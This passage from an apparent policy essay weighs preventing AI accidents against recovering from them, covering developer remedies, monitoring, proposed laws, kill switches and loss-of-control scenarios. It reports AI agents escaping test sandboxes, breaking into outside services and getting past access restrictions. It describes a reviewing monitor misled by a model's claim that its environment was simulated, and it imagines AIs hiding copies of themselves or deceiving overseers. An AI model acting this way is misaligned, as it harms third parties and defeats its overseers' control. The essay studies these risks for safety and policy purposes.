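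### Preventive remedies

Both companies now rely less on any one barrier. Anthropic admitted that it had depended largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI is building isolation so that breaking into one service should not be enough to reach the internet. These changes delayed some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and the company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

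Anthropic also asked its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It wants the instructions to set a rule, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than state that there is no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the rule still applies, but a statement that there is no access would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

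One of the easier remedies is to make sure that the task is possible. OpenAI's test contained 898 tasks, and none of its models had solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, which left it no safe way to finish. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop.

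In October, Anthropic took the more drastic step of cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic cut access even though it judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had minimal effects.

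This is close to Kletz's idea of inherent safety, because a model that has no connection cannot misuse one. It makes the tests less realistic, a drawback that Anthropic had acknowledged in July. It also addresses only part of the problem, because Anthropic's October disclosure covered the company's everyday use of Claude as well as its tests, and an agent that can't use the web is much less useful for that work.

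### Faster detection and outside investigation

Other remedies are meant to get agents out of a hazardous state before they do harm. Anthropic built a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

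Recovery of this kind depends on catching the early signs. In July, the agents got back onto the internet about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a response within an hour of their getting online would have been soon enough. If the first alert had come during the break-in itself, an hour would have been too slow, because the agents shared the first secrets they took from Hugging Face's servers within half an hour.

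OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the monitoring would detect a new incident, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with knowledge of this one and the next may look different. Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

When Anthropic tested its monitors against its own incidents, the new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Carlucci and colleagues had warned that an agent's explanation could mislead a human reviewer, and this test showed that automated reviewers can be misled too. A monitor needs some evidence that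 the agent did not write, such as a record of which addresses the agent contacted.

Better training has helped, but not enough to replace the other measures. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

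Outside investigation helps more with learning than with immediate recovery. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, studied the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report in August. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic's explanation had changed substantially in less than six weeks, which is a good reason to involve investigators from outside the company that ran the tests.

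Replaying old incidents can show whether a remedy would have stopped them, but not how often new ones begin. To measure that, the companies could count the runs that start with an unintended route to the internet and record how many of them someone stops before an agent uses the route.

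## How do laws and proposals for autonomous AI divide between prevention and recovery?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose their own remedies after the incidents of 2026. A law could require similar measures from every developer, including those that have not yet had an accident. California and the European Union already have rules on reporting serious incidents, but developers usually report after something has gone wrong. The strongest American proposals for prevention were still in Congress in early December 2026.

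### Approval before release

Three of these proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main preventive power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
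| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Senate bill with no Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but without binding federal standards | Revised House bill with no Republican backer |

If a law requires approval only for release, that approval may come too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. But in that case the testing itself was dangerous, so such a law would also have to cover how testers isolate a model.

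The SAFE AI Act would also let a Commerce Department centre limit growth in a model's capabilities or in the resources used to develop it. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research. This is prevention at an earlier stage, because it could keep companies from building systems faster than people learn to oversee them.

The drawback is that most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the delayed measures would have begun in mid-2028. Until then, officials would mainly use the law to interrupt dangerous activity that somebody had already noticed.

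The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Courts would apply this rule after a loss, but a company could try to prevent the loss to avoid paying for it. That incentive weakens when the possible damage is greater than everything the company owns.

The US government already reviews some models without such a law. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review before release, although a letter from senators says that many questions remain about how it will work (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The Center for American Progress argues that approval has become normal practice. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, then released it widely after the administration agreed in July. An informal arrangement like this can delay a dangerous release, but developers can't be sure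 what standard they have to meet, and a later administration could abandon it.

Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Because the threshold concerns possible harm, a regulator could act before anyone died, but it would have to show that a model could cause a disaster on that scale, which is difficult if nobody yet knows how the disaster would happen. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

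### Limits on what an AI system may do

Regulators can also allow an AI system into use but restrict what it does there. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose "bounded autonomy" for AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks. They argue that an AI trained on past events may behave unpredictably during a new kind of crisis, especially when one failure sets off others. They therefore divide decisions between people and machines in four ways, which a power company might use like this:

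- **Human out of the loop.** The AI balances the load on the grid within milliseconds, inside fixed safety limits, because no person could act in time.
- **Human on the loop.** The AI schedules routine maintenance while an operator watches and can override it.
- **Human in the loop.** The AI proposes how to restore power to a district but cannot start until an operator approves.
- **Human in command.** During a large blackout, managers decide which goals matter most and what the AI may do.

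Requiring approval in advance is prevention, because an operator can reject a dangerous action before it happens. An override is often recovery, since the AI may already have made the mistake. A company that calls both "human oversight" could lead people to believe it can prevent errors that it can only interrupt once they have started.

Either arrangement depends on what the operator can do. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, lists what the person responsible needs for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. These are close to Leveson's conditions for recovery before a loss. AI agents make all of them harder to meet. A supervisor may see only the final result of a long task, and another company may hold the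 records of the earlier steps.

The number of approvals also matters. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and an operator needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take ten hours. The company then has to hire more operators, require approval only for the most dangerous actions, or accept that people will approve requests without reading them.

Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, which is when their scheme gives people the most responsibility. They recommend simulations and exercises but have not tested whether operators trained this way would take over in time. The scheme is therefore more useful for assigning decisions than for showing that the assignment will work.

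The EU AI Act of 2024 requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible and to include, where relevant, limits that the system cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that such laws seldom explain in detail how to meet these requirements. Technical documents from the International Organization for Standardization are more specific. One discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI, much as the Therac-20's protective circuits surrounded its software.

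### Proving that an AI system stays within its limits

A more ambitious form of prevention would require mathematical evidence that an AI system cannot do unacceptable harm. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

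For a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity moves through the lines, and the specification could be that no line may carry more than its rated load. The verifier would check the AI's plan before anyone used it. Engineers would not have to understand how the AI produced the plan.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this. The closest working systems are narrower, such as the F-16's collision avoidance and the mobile robot with several verified backups. For AI agents, Doshi and colleagues have proposed enforceable limits on where data can go. None of these proves that a general-purpose agent is safe on the open internet.

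The main objection is that the world model may be wrong, as it was for the vehicle whose brakes worked less well on a wet road. Suppose that in July 2026 an engineer had modelled OpenAI's test environment and listed only the agents' direct connections to the internet. The engineer could have proved that, in the model, blocking those connections would keep the agents offline. But the agents reached the internet through a shared service with its own access, which the model would have left out. An agent that deals with people is even harder to model, because its effects depend on how they respond to what it tells them.

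Supporters can reply that a world model may include uncertainty, and that a monitor can switch to a simple backup when events differ from the model's predictions. This is a good reply if the machine has a safe backup and time to use it, but the guarantee then depends partly on recovery. The approach is therefore most useful for limited tasks in well-understood surroundings. A government that demanded such proofs for every AI product would probably get proofs about unrealistic models.

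### Reporting incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. A year later, the state was still deciding how to implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect those decisions to affect AI governance well beyond California.

As passed, the law requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Three of the four kinds of incident listed in the law involve harm that has already happened, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke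 it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the fourth kind can require a report about a hazardous state before a loss occurs. Under these definitions, a developer whose agent broke into another company without deceiving or injuring anyone might not have to report the break-in. This is a serious gap because such near-disasters are more common than disasters, and regulators could learn from them.

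The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers more of the period before a loss. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it agrees to make a first report within these times after learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to another place
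- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

A stolen model may not have harmed anybody yet, so the five-day report can alert a regulator to a hazardous state, but it may come too late to prevent the loss. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face three days after they got online, so a company with five days to report could have met the deadline after the break-in. OpenAI also had not detected the agents' internet access, so it could not have reported it. These reports will usually do more to help other companies prevent the next incident than to stop the current one.

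Some proposals would give regulators earlier notice. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models as well as incidents, even when only the company used the model. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, based on signs such as deception and resistance to shutdown. At level 1, researchers have seen these signs only in experiments. At level 3, several incidents in real use show the same pattern. At level 5, the controls have fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. A government could use such a scale to require more safeguards at levels 2 and 3. If it waited until level 5, it could do little except limit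 the damage.

### Kill switches and circuit breakers

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it is meant to ensure that the largest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or gets out of human control. Developers would also have to report incidents and keep records for investigators. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

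A kill switch lets people stop an AI system, but they still have to know when to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI needed better information more than it needed a switch, because it was able to stop its agents and did so once it understood what they were doing.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for much larger emergencies, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The framework separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. In an accident, AI systems may interact too quickly for people to intervene, as trading programs can in a stock market crash. Disconnecting the systems from each other should stop the problem. An adversarial AI works against the people trying to stop it, so it may adapt to each measure they take.

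Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast or shut down nuclear reactors. For adversarial cases, officials would deliberately take increasingly strong measures and keep each one in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

| Scale of response | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
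|---|---|---|
| Class 0: at most one data centre | Automatic kill switches and limits on speed | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: major restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders and division of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

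The framework also requires people to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions. An adversarial AI might hide copies of itself in pieces on thousands of home devices, then reassemble them when the networks come back. OpenAI's restart in July was a small example of what can happen when people restore a service before removing the threat.

Accidents and adversarial emergencies may be hard to tell apart at the start. OpenAI's responders saw a broken service and a security hole, and didn't recognize that a group of agents was looking for a way out. If officials mistake an adversarial case for an accident, they may reset the circuit breaker and give the AI another chance. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges this as a major limitation.

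False alarms are another problem for automatic responses. Suppose a national circuit breaker checks for danger once a day and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. It would cause a mistaken shutdown about once every three years. If real emergencies came once in 30 years, there would be about eleven false alarms for each real emergency. People might accept that rate from a breaker that pauses one company's agents for an hour, but not from one that disconnects hospitals. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the largest shutdowns.

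If a breaker itself malfunctions, the recommended default is to disconnect the AI. This is sensible for an agent that writes code, but it could be dangerous for an AI that runs a water system unless staff can operate the pumps by hand.

### Preparing a country for ordinary AI accidents

Jackson (2026), a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, makes a different case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems with many complicated and tightly linked parts. AI agents add speed and unpredictable behaviour to systems that are already like this. That some accidents are inevitable does not mean any particular one is, but it is a good reason to prepare.

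Jackson compares AI accidents to fires and looks for "firebreaks" that would keep them from spreading. For example, a person who lets an agent manage their money could keep a second account that the agent cannot use. A company could limit how many orders an agent may place per hour, so that a mistake does not produce thousands of them. A water company could keep the ability to run without AI. A data centre operator could build in a way to stop one customer's misbehaving system without switching off everyone else's.

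Many of these measures are preventive in Leveson's sense. The limit on orders keeps the company out of a state in which an agent could order enough parts to ruin it. The second bank account helps with recovery, because it lets its owner keep paying bills after a loss.

Jackson also claims that resilience could help a country compete. In one illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the country that adopted it first. How long this takes depends on how close accident costs are to AI's benefits. In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the first country 98. The first country gains 2 a year, so it is 10 ahead when the second adopts AI five years later. The second country's accidents cost about 93 a year, so it gains about 7 a year and catches up in roughly two years. If accidents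 cost the first country only 20 a year, it is 400 ahead after five years, and the second country would need 400 years to catch up because it closes the gap by just 1 a year.

Resilience is therefore a strong competitive advantage only if AI accidents cost nearly as much as AI is worth, or more. Jackson acknowledges that it matters less when accidents cost little. He also deliberately focuses on futures between great abundance and human extinction, so his analysis does not show that resilience would be enough in the worst cases.

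### Is resilience the easier route?

Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike slowing AI development or aligning AI with human values. Some measures fit this description. A company can limit an agent's permissions or keep a manual backup without waiting for a new law or a scientific discovery. Stores of food and spare power equipment would also be useful in a war or a natural disaster, so they are worth having even if no AI escapes control.

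Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" to mean both making society better able to survive an emergency shutdown of networks or power and hardening systems so that people can always regain control. In one example of hardening, robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control, and their hardware would enforce this. In another, people could always shut down large power systems by hand, and no cyberattack could prevent this.

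Leveson would classify this hardening as prevention. The hazardous state is one in which nobody can stop the AI, and the safety constraint is that a physical means of stopping it must always work. Gruetzemacher's claim therefore shows, at most, that some preventive engineering is easier than slowing AI development or solving alignment, not that recovery is easier than prevention.

Hardening on a national or global scale would not be easy either. Gruetzemacher wants experts to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, which faces the same difficulty as any list of hazards. The work would need significant resources, and Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage it. Many of the measures would have limited effect unless most countries adopted them. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted even on the existing research into how to feed people after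 a catastrophe.

By December 2026, the US government had used informal pressure to influence at least one model's release, while the Kill Switch Act was still a bill. This counts against the idea that only resilience is politically possible, though one case doesn't show that prevention is easy.

Preparing for a shutdown can still make other measures more effective. Suppose damage from a runaway AI starts at $1 billion and doubles every day. If a shutdown would cost $100 billion and officials wait until the damage reaches that amount, they act after nearly a week. If backups cut the cost of the shutdown to $10 billion, they act after a little over three days. Gruetzemacher proposes thresholds of roughly this kind. Officials would do better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm it would prevent, which might lead them to act on the first day.

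### Losses of control that nobody could reverse

The case against relying on recovery is strongest for an AI that is far more capable than people and would try to keep them from stopping it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would not get a second chance against such a system. The AI would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so the first clear warning might come too late for a response to work.

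Gruetzemacher replies that people do not have to outsmart such an AI if its options run into physical or mathematical limits. A program cannot move a mechanical switch that has no connection to a computer. It might persuade someone to move it, though, and Gruetzemacher accepts that persuasion would remain a danger. The aim is to leave the AI only with methods that may fail or expose it, which would improve people's chances of regaining control but not guarantee it.

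People could also permanently lose control of AI systems that never deceived them. Over many years, hospitals, power companies and governments might come to depend on AI while their staff forgot how to work without it. Each step could seem reasonable, and no single event would trigger a circuit breaker. By the time people wanted to switch the systems off, doing so might kill more people than leaving them on. Organisations would help prevent this by keeping manual skills and equipment in use, but only if they started before they needed them.

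Nobody can say how likely either outcome is, since neither has happened, but even a small chance matters. If nobody can reverse a hazardous state, the share not recovered in the earlier formula for losses is 100%, and the only way to reduce losses is to enter the state less often. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to nearly 5% over 50 years.

Publishing a model's weights is already common, and it is irreversible because anyone can download them and no regulator can retrieve every copy. An order to halt the model would bind the developer but might not reach a copy on a stranger's computer. If the model is dangerous enough for this to matter, the government has to act before the weights are published.
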